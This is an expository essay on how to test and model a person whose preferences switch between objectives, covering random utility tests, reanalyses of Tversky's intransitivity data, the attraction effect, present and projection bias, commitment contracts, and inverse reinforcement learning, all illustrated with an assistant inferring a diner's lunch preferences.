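A failure can mean either that the person has cyclical preferences or that the menu depends on the trigger. The second is possible because the model assumes that the probability of each ordering is the same for every menu. Suppose the student offered the alumni centre or the library only on Mondays, the library or the coffee shop only on Wednesdays, and the coffee shop or the alumni centre only on Fridays. The adviser would choose the nearer place every time, and the three probabilities would add up to 3, even though her orderings would be as consistent as before.

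### Adding an option to the menu

A second test is to add an option to the menu. In a random utility model, this can never make an existing option more popular, a condition economists call regularity. Each of Ruth's orderings satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so whenever she takes salad with pizza on the menu, she would also have taken it without pizza. Salad's share therefore can't rise when the canteen adds pizza.

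With three options, a modeller can calculate how often each ordering is active. If salad is removed from the menu, Ruth switches to soup on exactly the days when her ordering is salad, soup, fries. The share of such days is therefore the share on which she chooses soup when only soup and fries are available, minus the share on which she chooses it when all three are. Regularity ensures that none of these differences is negative, so for three options it is the only condition that the choice probabilities have to meet.

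For longer lists, the modeller can record what each possible ordering would choose from each observed menu, then check whether some weighted average of these records reproduces the observed shares. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* describes the geometry of this test, which also works for choice rules other than orderings. The calculation grows quickly, since five options have 120 orderings and ten have more than 3.6 million.

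### Tversky's gamblers

The best-known evidence for cyclical preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Participants chose between pairs of gambles drawn as wheels of chance, from a series of five in which the prize rose as the chance of winning fell. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first and last gambles and take the better chance. Their preferences would then form a cycle. He showed each pair 20 times, mixed with unrelated pairs to make earlier answers harder to remember, for a total of 400 choices over five weekly sessions. He counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time, and reported that some participants' preferences formed cycles.

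The three-ordering example shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle test to Tversky's figures instead. The choice shares of two of his eight participants satisfied every inequality. The other six broke at least one, but only one participant did so by more than chance could plausibly explain, and a second was borderline. Tversky had also picked these eight from 18 volunteers because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to cycles. Even by his own majority criterion, the evidence is weaker than he thought, because Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the majority cycles was statistically significant under a correct test.

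Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with the prizes in 2007 dollars, from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. They added a set of gambles each worth $8.80 on average and another set with gift certificates as prizes, such as about 40 film rentals. Within each set, each student chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times, and at the end played one of the chosen gambles for real.

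This gave 54 sets of data, three per student. The test rejected the model for two of them, both from the same student. With a 5% rate of false alarms, it would be expected to reject two or three even if the model were true of everybody. To check that the test could detect a failure, the researchers simulated people from 1,000 sets of probabilities that broke the inequalities. The test rejected the model for 76.6% of them.

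They also showed that counting cycles is misleading. Someone who draws a fresh ordering for each question may answer "a over b" under one ordering and "c over a" under another. With the three orderings above, she would complete a cycle in a third of all rounds of three questions (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other) without ever having a cyclical preference. Among the students, the two data sets that failed contained 29 and 46 cyclical triples, while those that passed contained between 0 and 55.

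Results from other studies are mostly similar. Regenwetter and colleagues found no significant failures in a study of five people with many repetitions, although four of twelve grey jays failed in a study of food hoarding. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same triangle test to people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe, who chose 15 times from each pair of five items. Their choices varied, but in a way that a mixture of consistent orderings can produce.

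These results count against cyclical preferences and don't rule out switching, but they don't show that people switch. The random utility model includes people whose ordering never changes. It also fits someone with the single ordering a > b > c who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, since 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, thinks a fixed ordering with occasional errors is the most common pattern among the 18 students.

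Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, argue that earlier studies disagreed about transitivity because they modelled the variation in people's choices differently. They therefore ask in what way each person's preferences are transitive, and find that the answer differs between people. A random utility model that suits one person may therefore not suit another.

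Some evidence of cycles remains. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people violated the majority criterion in predictable ways. It suggests that people compare gambles one feature at a time, but a mixture of orderings could also produce such violations. A 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna poses a stronger challenge. Birnbaum reanalysed it with a method that separates cycles from mistaken choices, and Butler's *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* (2020) reports that the results generally supported the original evidence of cycles. If some people do have cyclical preferences over some gambles, no collection of utility functions drawn at random will describe those preferences.

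### Whether each choice is a fresh draw

Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak, but objects to the way Regenwetter and colleagues tested for them. Their significance test on the observed shares assumes that each choice is an independent draw, as if the person picked a new ordering for every question. But if Ruth is hungry when she answers one question, she will probably still be hungry when she answers the next.

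Very different people can have the same choice shares. Suppose an experimenter asks three people to choose between a and b, b and c, and c and a, once each in every round, and compares their choices.

| How the person chooses | a over b, b over c, c over a | Rounds with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one of the three orderings afresh for each question | 2/3 each | 1 in 3 |
| Draws one of the three orderings for the whole round | 2/3 each | none |
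| Has a cyclical preference in every round, a > b > c > a in two-thirds of rounds and the reverse in the rest | 2/3 each | all |

All three pass the triangle test, although the last should fail it. Birnbaum gives a similar example and recommends analysing the pattern of answers within each round instead of the shares. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that would allow this analysis.

Birnbaum compared every round of Tversky's gambles with every other round for each of 18 students. If each choice were an independent draw with constant probabilities, neighbouring rounds should agree no more often than distant ones. Agreement declined as the rounds got further apart for 15 of the students, and a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum and Bahra, a few people perfectly followed one ordering for at least 40 trials in total and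 later perfectly followed the opposite ordering. Independent draws would almost never produce such runs, but switching between lasting objectives would produce them easily.

A gradual change could produce them too. Birnbaum describes a gambler who values gambles with one formula, in which a single number sets how strongly he responds to the chance of winning. As this number falls from 0.7 to 0.4, his ordering of the five gambles passes through two intermediate orderings and ends up completely reversed. A modeller who saw only the first and last orderings would report two utility functions.

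Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the original analysis by counting how often each student reversed a choice between one showing of a pair and the next. Twenty showings have 19 gaps between them, and if the draws are independent with a constant probability θ, a reversal occurs at each gap with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the expected number of reversals is 38θ(1 − θ). Of 540 such tests, 17 (about 3%) were significant, fewer than the expected number of false alarms. They also examined two statistics that Birnbaum proposed in a later paper, and found that the rate of false alarms changed with the choice probabilities and even with which gamble the analyst labelled as a success. No student failed these tests on all three sets of gambles, although the sets alternated throughout the session.

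The reply is less decisive than it looks, because counting reversals is a poor way to detect slow change. A student who chooses one gamble with probability 0.6 in the first ten showings and 0.8 in the last ten will reverse 7.6 times on average, compared with 8.0 for a student with a constant probability of 0.7. Luck typically moves the count by about 2, so a single pair would hardly ever reveal the change. Birnbaum's comparison of rounds pools all ten pairs, so it is more likely to detect a drift that affects the whole ordering.

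Cha and colleagues argue more convincingly that the triangle inequalities don't require independent draws or constant probabilities. If the mix of orderings changes during the session, the average over the session is still a mix of orderings, provided that each pair comes up evenly throughout. Only the calculation of statistical significance needs those assumptions. When they dropped the first four showings of every pair to allow for a warm-up period, the model fitted about as well as before.

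The result did change for Student 4, whose choices from Tversky's gambles had violated the inequalities, but not significantly. Without the early trials, the violation became significant. Birnbaum had singled out the same student, whose choices formed one particular cycle among four gambles in 12 of the 20 rounds. Independent draws from consistent orderings would produce that cycle in at most 31.6% of rounds. He cautioned that the result might be due to chance, since testing five groups of four gambles gave five chances to find such a cycle. Birnbaum continued the dispute in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013, online 2023), arguing that shares alone can lead to wrong conclusions when choices are not independent.

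Dependence between Ruth's choices is useful to a modeller, who can use it to check whether one objective stays active for a while. This requires a log that keeps her choices in order, because a table of how often she chose each option leaves the order out.

### The attraction effect

Marketing research challenges regularity more directly. Suppose a diner is choosing between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a three-star restaurant 5 minutes away. A guidebook then adds a four-star restaurant 35 minutes away. It has worse food and a longer drive than the five-star restaurant, but better food than the three-star one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) the attraction effect, in which adding such a decoy tends to raise the share of people who choose the option that clearly beats it, here the five-star restaurant.

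A random utility model can't allow this. If the diner cares about food and distance, all his orderings put the five-star restaurant above the decoy, so the decoy is never his first choice and adding it should change nothing. The argument also applies to experiments that compare two groups of people, one with the decoy and one without. If everybody satisfied regularity, the group average would too, so if the decoy raises the share of people choosing the five-star restaurant, at least some of them must violate regularity.

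Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when they described options by numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, but found little sign of it when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also had trouble producing it with pictures and verbal descriptions that year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed attempts did not meet. For example, people have to notice that one option beats the decoy, and they must not already have a strong preference between the original two.

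Both sides expect the effect when the comparison with the decoy is easy, but not everywhere. Most real menus do not present their options as two columns of numbers, so a random utility model may still fit choices in a canteen even though it fails on a questionnaire. Where the effect does occur, a modeller who wants to keep the orderings must let the probability of each depend on the menu. The decoy then makes the food-first ordering more likely. But the diner may equally have one objective and use the decoy as an easy reason for settling a close decision.

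### When the shares fit several sets of orderings

Even when a random utility model fits perfectly, it may not determine which orderings the person has. Choices from pairs are especially uninformative. Someone who switches evenly between a > b > c and c > b > a chooses each option from every pair half the time, and so does someone who uses all six orderings equally often. Choices from all three options distinguish them, because the first person never chooses b and the second chooses it a third of the time.

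Adding every possible menu is enough for three options but not for four. Four options have 24 orderings, which leaves 23 probabilities to find, since they must add up to 1. The six pairs, four triples and one full menu supply only 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent shares. In one account of Ruth, she switches evenly between these two orderings:

- salad > soup > fries > pizza
- soup > salad > pizza > fries

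In another account, she switches evenly between these:

- salad > soup > pizza > fries
- soup > salad > fries > pizza

Both accounts predict the same shares from every menu. If salad and soup are both available, she takes each half the time. If only one of them is available, she takes it. If neither is, she splits evenly between fries and pizza. But suppose an assistant sees her take salad over soup and has to choose between fries and pizza for her while the same utility function is active. The first account implies that it should choose fries, and the second implies pizza. The shares can't show which account is right, however many lunches the log contains, but seeing her make both choices while the same function was active would.

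Researchers have looked for conditions that remove the ambiguity. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that choices between gambles identify the probabilities uniquely if every utility function values a gamble by its average utility. In 2022, Turansick worked out which choice data have only one explanation. In 2024, Suleymanov showed that there is always exactly one explanation with a property called branching independence. Roughly, this means that the order of a person's top options carries no information about the order of the rest. For Ruth, this explanation assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four orderings described above. It is unique because it assumes away the connection that the assistant needs to know.

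Limiting Ruth to two orderings helps more. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied this case in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (2018). Suppose one ordering is active 70% of the time and the other 30%. Ruth must then choose any given option over another on 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of occasions, and her choices between pairs reveal both orderings. If she takes salad over soup on 70% of occasions and fries over pizza on 70%, the more frequent ordering ranks salad above soup and fries above pizza. The ambiguity returns only if the two orderings are equally frequent, as they were in the example.

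The model is also easier to refute. Suppose Ruth's ordering is salad > soup > fries 70% of the time and fries > soup > salad the other 30%. She then chooses soup over fries 70% of the time and soup over salad 30% of the time. Soup beats fries only under the first ordering and salad only under the second, so she should never choose it when all three are available. If she sometimes orders it as a compromise, the model is wrong. Fries, which have a 30% share against either rival, must keep exactly 30% against both together. Manzini and Mariotti proved that, apart from special cases such as equal frequencies, the model requires only these two properties and regularity. The model also rules out the adviser's majority cycle, since majority choices always follow the more frequent ordering.

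Real shares will not fall on exactly four values, so a modeller has to allow for sampling variation and probably for slips. Fixed probabilities also rule out the attraction effect. Manzini and Mariotti therefore considered a version in which the probability of each ordering may change with the menu. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) defines the dual model in this general form, with two utility functions and any rule for setting each menu's probability. This version can reproduce the attraction effect, but it does not predict which option a decoy will help. Data can still refute it, because a person with two orderings can never choose more than two different options from the same menu. But a 70% share for salad over soup and a 70% share for fries over pizza no longer have to come from the same ordering, so both accounts of Ruth's four lunches fit again.

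## Testing whether time, hunger or craving sets off the switch

Modellers can fall back on a random utility model when they can't see what makes the active utility function change. Suppose the canteen also records when Ruth places each order and when she last ate. She may order a week ahead or at the counter, and be hungry or full, which makes four combinations. She can choose salad or fries in each, so there are 16 possible patterns of behaviour, and an unrestricted switching model fits all of them.

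If hunger is the trigger, Ruth picks fries whenever she is hungry, even when ordering for next week, and salad whenever she is full. If the date is the trigger, she picks fries at the counter, even straight after a meal, and salad whenever she orders ahead, even when she is hungry. The two explanations therefore predict different choices only when she orders ahead while hungry or at the counter while full.

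### Present bias as a date trigger

Economists usually write present bias with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson popularised in 1997. On day t, a person values a stream of satisfactions u at

U_t = u_t + β(δ·u_{t+1} + δ²·u_{t+2} + δ³·u_{t+3} + …).

The number δ represents Strotz's constant-rate discounting, which never leads a person to change a plan. The number β is an extra weight on everything after today. Suppose δ is 1, β is 0.7, and the person can have 10 on Tuesday or 12 on Wednesday.

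| | 10 on Tuesday | 12 on Wednesday | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | to wait |
| Judged on Tuesday | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | the 10 |

With these numbers, the model predicts that she reverses her choice only if Wednesday's reward is between 10 and about 14.3 (10 divided by 0.7). It also predicts that she never plans to take the 10 and then decides to wait, and never changes her mind between Sunday and Monday, when both rewards are still in the future. A reversal outside that range, or of either of these two kinds, would count against the model.

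Ruth's two lunches arrive at the same moment, but some of their benefits come later. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) give an example in which a healthy snack is worth 25 at once and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 at once and 100 later. If β is 0.7, the unhealthy snack is worth more at the moment of eating, 170 against 165. A week ahead, when all the benefits lie in the future, the healthy one is worth more, 157.5 against 140.

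As with Strotz's consumer, the date determines which utility function applies to Tuesday's 10 and Wednesday's 12. If we label rewards by their delay instead of their date, a single function covers every day. It always ranks 10 now above 12 in one day, and 12 in two days above 10 in one day. The modeller therefore needs only β and δ to describe this kind of switching. But an assistant has to order lunch for a particular Tuesday, and the person still ranks that day's lunches differently depending on the date.

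*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a post on AI control, describes a person with a long-term reward that fades slowly with delay and a short-term reward that fades fast. Both weights reset at every turn, so she plans for the long term but abandons the plan when a pleasure comes within reach. Keeping the first turn's weights permanently would remove this conflict, but short-term pleasures would then count for almost nothing after a few turns.

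A reversal over time may have a cause other than present bias. If Ruth has present bias, she should already prefer 10 at once to 12 a day later when asked on Monday. If she would have waited on Monday but not on Tuesday, her utility function itself has changed, perhaps because a bill arrived. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, examined the same people's choices about money both within a single day and over time. At least half chose consistently over time, and about half of the others had shown no present bias in their answers on a single day. A study that questions people only once would misclassify this last group.

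### Costly restraint and a hot mode

Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer are both present at every choice, so nothing has to trigger a switch between them. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine also use two selves in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006). A short-run self, who cares only about the current moment, makes each choice. A long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so lowers its own utility, and the loss grows with the immediate pleasure given up.

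Suppose the cost is the square of the pleasure forgone, divided by 10.

| Option | Overall value | Immediate pleasure | Value minus cost, no ice cream on the menu | Value minus cost, ice cream on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 9 | 2 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Fries | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Ice cream | 1 | 10 | – | 1.0 |

Ruth chooses salad from the short menu and fries from the long one, which breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Her long-run objective is the same for both menus, but ice cream on the long menu increases the effort needed to follow it. A modeller who assigned an objective to each ordering would give her two, with ice cream triggering the switch. The reversal requires this effort to rise ever more steeply with the pleasure forgone. If the effort were proportional to that pleasure, adding ice cream would increase the effort of choosing salad and fries by the same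 amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) comes closer to a switching model with an observable trigger. A drug user starts each period in a "cold" mode, in which he weighs all the consequences of his actions, including the risk of losing control. He then chooses an activity, such as going out, staying at home or entering a clinic. This choice and his history of use affect his chance of meeting a cue that puts him in a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug whatever his preferences are.

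A man who never wants the drug in the cold mode will still take it on 40% of evenings in a bar and 10% of evenings at home if a cue sets him off at those rates. The model predicts that he will use less when the cues disappear, even if the drug is as cheap and available as before, and that he will go out of his way to avoid the cues.

We could describe the hot mode as a second utility function with the drug at the top. Bernheim and Rangel instead describe it as a malfunction, citing evidence from neuroscience that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of pleasure. Both descriptions predict the same evenings, but an assistant that accepted the first would have to consider what the man wants in the hot mode, and one that accepted the second could ignore it. (Researchers have since applied two-system models to people who use online platforms.)

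### Hunger and the date in one experiment

Read and van Leeuwen separated the effect of hunger from the effect of choosing in advance, using 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive at a set time one week later, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later they returned and, without warning, let people choose again. Each visit took place either just after lunch, when most people were full, or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. This gave four combinations of visit times, with 50 people in each.

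| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Chose unhealthy ahead | Chose unhealthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

Hunger alone can't explain the last row, because these people were full both times and 23 of the 37 who had asked for fruit still switched to an unhealthy snack. Nor can the date alone explain the third column, where the share ranged from 26% to 78% even though everybody chose a week ahead. Across all four groups, about 70% of those who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds, compared with about 5% of those who had planned to eat something unhealthy. Present bias predicts this kind of lopsided pattern.

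Hunger seems to work differently from timing. People who were full when they chose a snack in advance asked for an unhealthy one 56% of the time if they would be hungry when it arrived, and 26% of the time if they would be full. They were largely planning for the hunger they expected, as someone with a single utility function that depends on hunger would. Ruth's order of a salad for a lunchtime when she will be hungry is a different kind of choice, and the experiment suggests that how close she is to lunch may matter more than how hungry she is.

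The forecasts were also biased. Hunger at the time of choosing should not affect what people want a week later, but it raised the share of unhealthy advance choices by about 19 points. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this error projection bias in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), and wrote it as

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the current state.

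α ranges from 0, for a person who foresees her future tastes perfectly, to 1, for a person who assumes they will stay as they are. In the snack experiment, hunger at the time of choosing moved advance choices by about 19 points and hunger at the time of eating moved them by about 33, which puts α very roughly at 19/52, or a little over a third. Read and van Leeuwen could not show that the two effects differed in size, so α might well be a half.

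Projection bias can produce Ruth's reversal without a second objective. Suppose salad is always worth 6 to her, and fries are worth 2 when she is full and 8 when she is hungry. If α is 0.4, then while full she expects Tuesday's fries to be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, so she orders the salad. At noon she is hungry and the fries are worth 8, so she changes her order. Her mistake was ordering the salad ahead of time, so an assistant that held her to it would be enforcing the mistake.

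The same bias appears in studies of stronger cravings. In *Altered States* (2007), Badger and colleagues asked 13 people in treatment for heroin addiction to value an extra dose of buprenorphine, their substitute drug. They valued it more highly just before their regular dose, when they were craving, than just after, even when they would not receive the extra dose for five days. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they did not foresee how curious they would become.

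### Measuring β with work and money

The snack experiment shows the direction of the change but not the size of β. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013; final version 2015) measured β with dull work. In week 1, participants at Berkeley divided tasks, such as copying blurry Greek letters, between weeks 2 and 3. Each task they put in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, they divided the work again, and a computer randomly picked one of their decisions from the two weeks for them to carry out.

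Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the decisions affected when people worked but not what they earned. Someone who feels fresh may underestimate how tiring the work will be, which is a form of projection bias, so the researchers had everyone do ten tasks of each kind before every decision.

The 80 participants in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2, but cut this to 24.1 when the week came. The estimate of β for work was 0.89. When the same people divided money between dates, β was 0.97, or 0.99 using only three-week delays. People can save or borrow money, so they need not spend it on the day they receive it. A person's β for work was also unrelated to her β for money, with a correlation of −0.05. A modeller predicting Ruth's lunches should therefore not estimate her β from questions about money.

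The date also affects people differently. By the researchers' individual estimates, 56% of participants had present bias over work, but 29% had the opposite bias and took on more work when the time came. A β below 1 cannot explain the second group's choices.

Later research supports the gap between money and other rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and corrected for the tendency to publish striking results. They estimated β at 0.94 for money, 0.75 for other rewards and somewhere in between for work. In the example of 10 on Tuesday or 12 on Wednesday, a person with a β of 0.75 still reverses her choice, but one with a β of 0.94 chooses to wait on both days. Imai, Rutter and Camerer's *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2019) covered 220 estimates from 28 articles and also found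 that the type of reward explained most of the variation, though it explained less after a correction for selective reporting. Some economists attribute part of any measured discounting to the complexity of valuing delayed rewards.

Two newer experiments suggest that early estimates may have understated present bias for work. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day online study in which people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. They chose about 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, which implies a β between 0.70 and 0.79. For money, β did not differ measurably from 1.

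Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when a decision was certain to take effect. If temptation is strongest when the consequence is certain, Augenblick and colleagues would have underestimated it, because they carried out only one of each person's many decisions.

### A consistent person who learns something

These experiments compare an early choice with a later one, and the person may learn something between the two. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask how much of the evidence is consistent with a person who has one unchanging objective and accurate expectations.

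In their version of the snack experiment, she has a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case she will prefer fruit by 5 units. Otherwise she will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. A week ahead she doesn't know how she will feel, so fruit is better on average, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. She therefore asks for fruit, then switches to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time, even though she has only one utility function and makes no mistake.

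Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under common assumptions about preferences, a record of early and late choices can rule out time-consistent preferences only if the later ranking of some options always reverses the earlier one. But even among Read and van Leeuwen's hungry participants, 18% of those who had planned to eat fruit stuck to it. In an example based on the work experiments, the same data give a present-bias parameter β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes people learn between the two dates and how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant.

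The gorged diner's case is possible, but it is a strained explanation for the whole literature, because in study after study the rare surprise would have to strongly favour the virtuous option while the common outcome slightly favoured the tempting one. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, cites a result that is harder to explain by changing tastes. Among thirsty people, 60% chose some juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both drinks were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30% chose the smaller one.

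Strack and Taubinsky show that how much a person would pay for an option can test whether she has a single objective when her choices alone can't. Suppose Ruth says every Monday how much of next month's pay she would give up to have salad instead of fries on Tuesday, and again at the counter on Tuesday. If she has one objective and accurate expectations, her Monday offer should equal the average of her Tuesday offers over many weeks. The gorged diner passes this test. She offers 0.2 in advance, and her later offers of 5 on one day in five and −1 on the other four also average 0.2. If Ruth offers 3 on Mondays and an average of −1 on Tuesdays, she fails. The test assumes that next month's money is worth the same to her on both days.

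Failing the test would not prove she has two objectives, since her expectations could be wrong. In a work experiment, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2021) studied how people responded to information about their own past choices, and rejected present bias as the only source of inconsistency. Their results fit optimism, such as expecting to have more time next week.

The modeller also needs Ruth's plans. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) found that it is very hard to work out what a model of inconsistent preferences rules out when the data show only the choices people carry out, unless the data contain several sequences of those choices.

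### Whether paying for commitment reveals two selves

A person who expects to change his mind may try to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a naive person who puts off cleaning his room every day because he expects to do it tomorrow. They contrast him with a sophisticated person, who foresees that he will keep putting it off and may promise his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow. Economists have often treated demand for such commitments as the clearest sign of conflict between a person's present and future selves.

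Gym contracts show how hard that sign is to interpret. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

A sophisticated member might choose the flat fee to make each visit free. But members on monthly contracts were also 17% more likely than those on annual contracts to stay beyond a year, even though they paid extra for the right to cancel each month. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the leading explanation is overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency. On that account, members choose the flat fee mostly because they overestimate how often they will go.

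In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested whether 1,248 gym members would choose to commit themselves to going to the gym. Each member chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if she went at least 8 times in the next four weeks. Other questions set the threshold at 12 or 16 visits. The conditional offer can never pay more, so it makes sense mainly as a way to push oneself to go. The share of members who took it was 64% at 8 visits, 49% at 12 and 32% at 16.

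Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% took these offers. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, which no ordinary self-control problem explains. The researchers checked whether people had confused the two kinds of contract, stopped paying attention or taken only contracts that would not bind them, but none of these accounted for the pattern. They conclude that many people misjudge what such an offer is worth. The hardest contract to go more was taken by 32%, about the same share as took contracts to go less, so take-up at that level is very weak evidence that people want to bind themselves.

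Carrera and colleagues show with a finer measure that noise does not explain everything. A member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than $8, she must also value the extra motivation to go. On average, members valued the change in their own behaviour at $1.78 to $3.00 per extra visit. The researchers estimated that members' β was 0.55 but that members believed it was 0.84, so members seem to have been partly aware of their present bias.

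Yet this measure did not predict who would take the contracts. When the researchers told members about their past attendance and warned them that people at the gym tend to overestimate their attendance, fewer took contracts to go more. Those who took these contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, partly because many missed their targets. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on saving, 55% of the low-income savers who chose their own savings plans and penalties defaulted and lost money.

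Augenblick and colleagues found a closer link between choosing commitment and present bias. In week 4 of their experiment, participants could choose whether the computer would probably carry out their advance plan or their later revision. When the choice was free, 59% favoured the plan. When revising their plans in the earlier weeks, this group had cut the coming week's work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. But when favouring the plan cost 25 cents, 91% favoured the revision. The results may differ from the gym study's because the offer was simpler and carried no penalty, and because participants had three weeks of experience with the tasks.

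Even a deliberate and well-informed purchase of commitment fits several models. A present-biased Ruth would pay to remove the fries because she expects to choose them and, in advance, would rather not. Bernheim and Rangel's drug user would pay to avoid the bar because he regards what he would do there as a malfunction. With only salad and fries on the menu, Fudenberg and Levine's Ruth would resist the fries anyway, but she would still give up as much as 2.5 units to have them removed, because she would lose that much by resisting. The modeller should also ask Ruth what she expects to choose if the fries stay. If she expects to choose salad and does so, she is paying to avoid the effort of restraint, and her purchase is not evidence that her objective will switch.

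## Recovering the objectives and the moments of switching from behaviour

Read and van Leeuwen decided what to offer people and when to ask, so they could compare choices made under different conditions. An AI assistant may have only a step-by-step log of what Ruth did. The log doesn't record how hungry she was or what she wanted, so the assistant has to work out both her objectives and when they changed. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods for this and have used them mostly to study mice.

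### Inferring a single reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of situations and actions, and usually knowledge of where each action leads. It also needs a rule that turns rewards into actions, so that it can find the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. The usual rule is Boltzmann choice. The person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The value Q of an action a in a situation s is its immediate reward r plus the value of whatever follows, discounted by a number γ between 0 and 1:

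Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

P(a in s) = exp Q(s, a) / (sum of exp Q(s, b) over all available actions b)

Ruth's fries gave her 3 at noon and −2 in the afternoon, or 1 in total if γ is 1. If salad gives her 1 at both times, it is worth 2, so she chooses it with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If salad were worth 3 more than fries instead of 1 more, she would choose it about 95% of the time.

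Inference runs the same calculation backwards. If Ruth takes salad on 73% of days, salad must be worth about 1 more than fries, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. Her choices don't determine whether the values are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11, or how each total divides between noon and the afternoon. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) note in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. Every method therefore needs a further rule for picking one, and the ambiguity gets worse if Ruth's planning may be biased.

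### The estimation loop

Now suppose Ruth has two reward functions, and the log doesn't show which was active at each step. If somebody had labelled the steps, the modeller could fit each function to its own steps. If the modeller already knew both functions, he could calculate which was more likely to be active at any step. He has neither the labels nor the functions, so he starts with a guess and improves the two in turn:

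1. Decide how many reward functions to use, and guess their values and how often the person switches.
2. For every step in the log, calculate how probable it is that each function was active.
3. Refit each reward function to the whole log, giving most weight to the steps where it was probably active. Refit the switching rule too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation. To see how step 2 works, suppose Ruth's two objectives are health and pleasure, and that they start out equally likely. In the canteen she first picks up a salad bowl, which has a probability of 0.8 if health is active and 0.2 if pleasure is. The probability that health was active is then

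0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Her objective persists from one action to the next with probability 0.9. Before she acts again, the probability that health is active has therefore slipped to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. She then walks to the dessert counter, which has a probability of 0.3 under health and 0.7 under pleasure. The new figure is

0.74 × 0.3 / (0.74 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.7) ≈ 0.55.

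The modeller can directly compare the four possible histories. The fall from 0.8 to 0.55 does not by itself show that Ruth probably switched.

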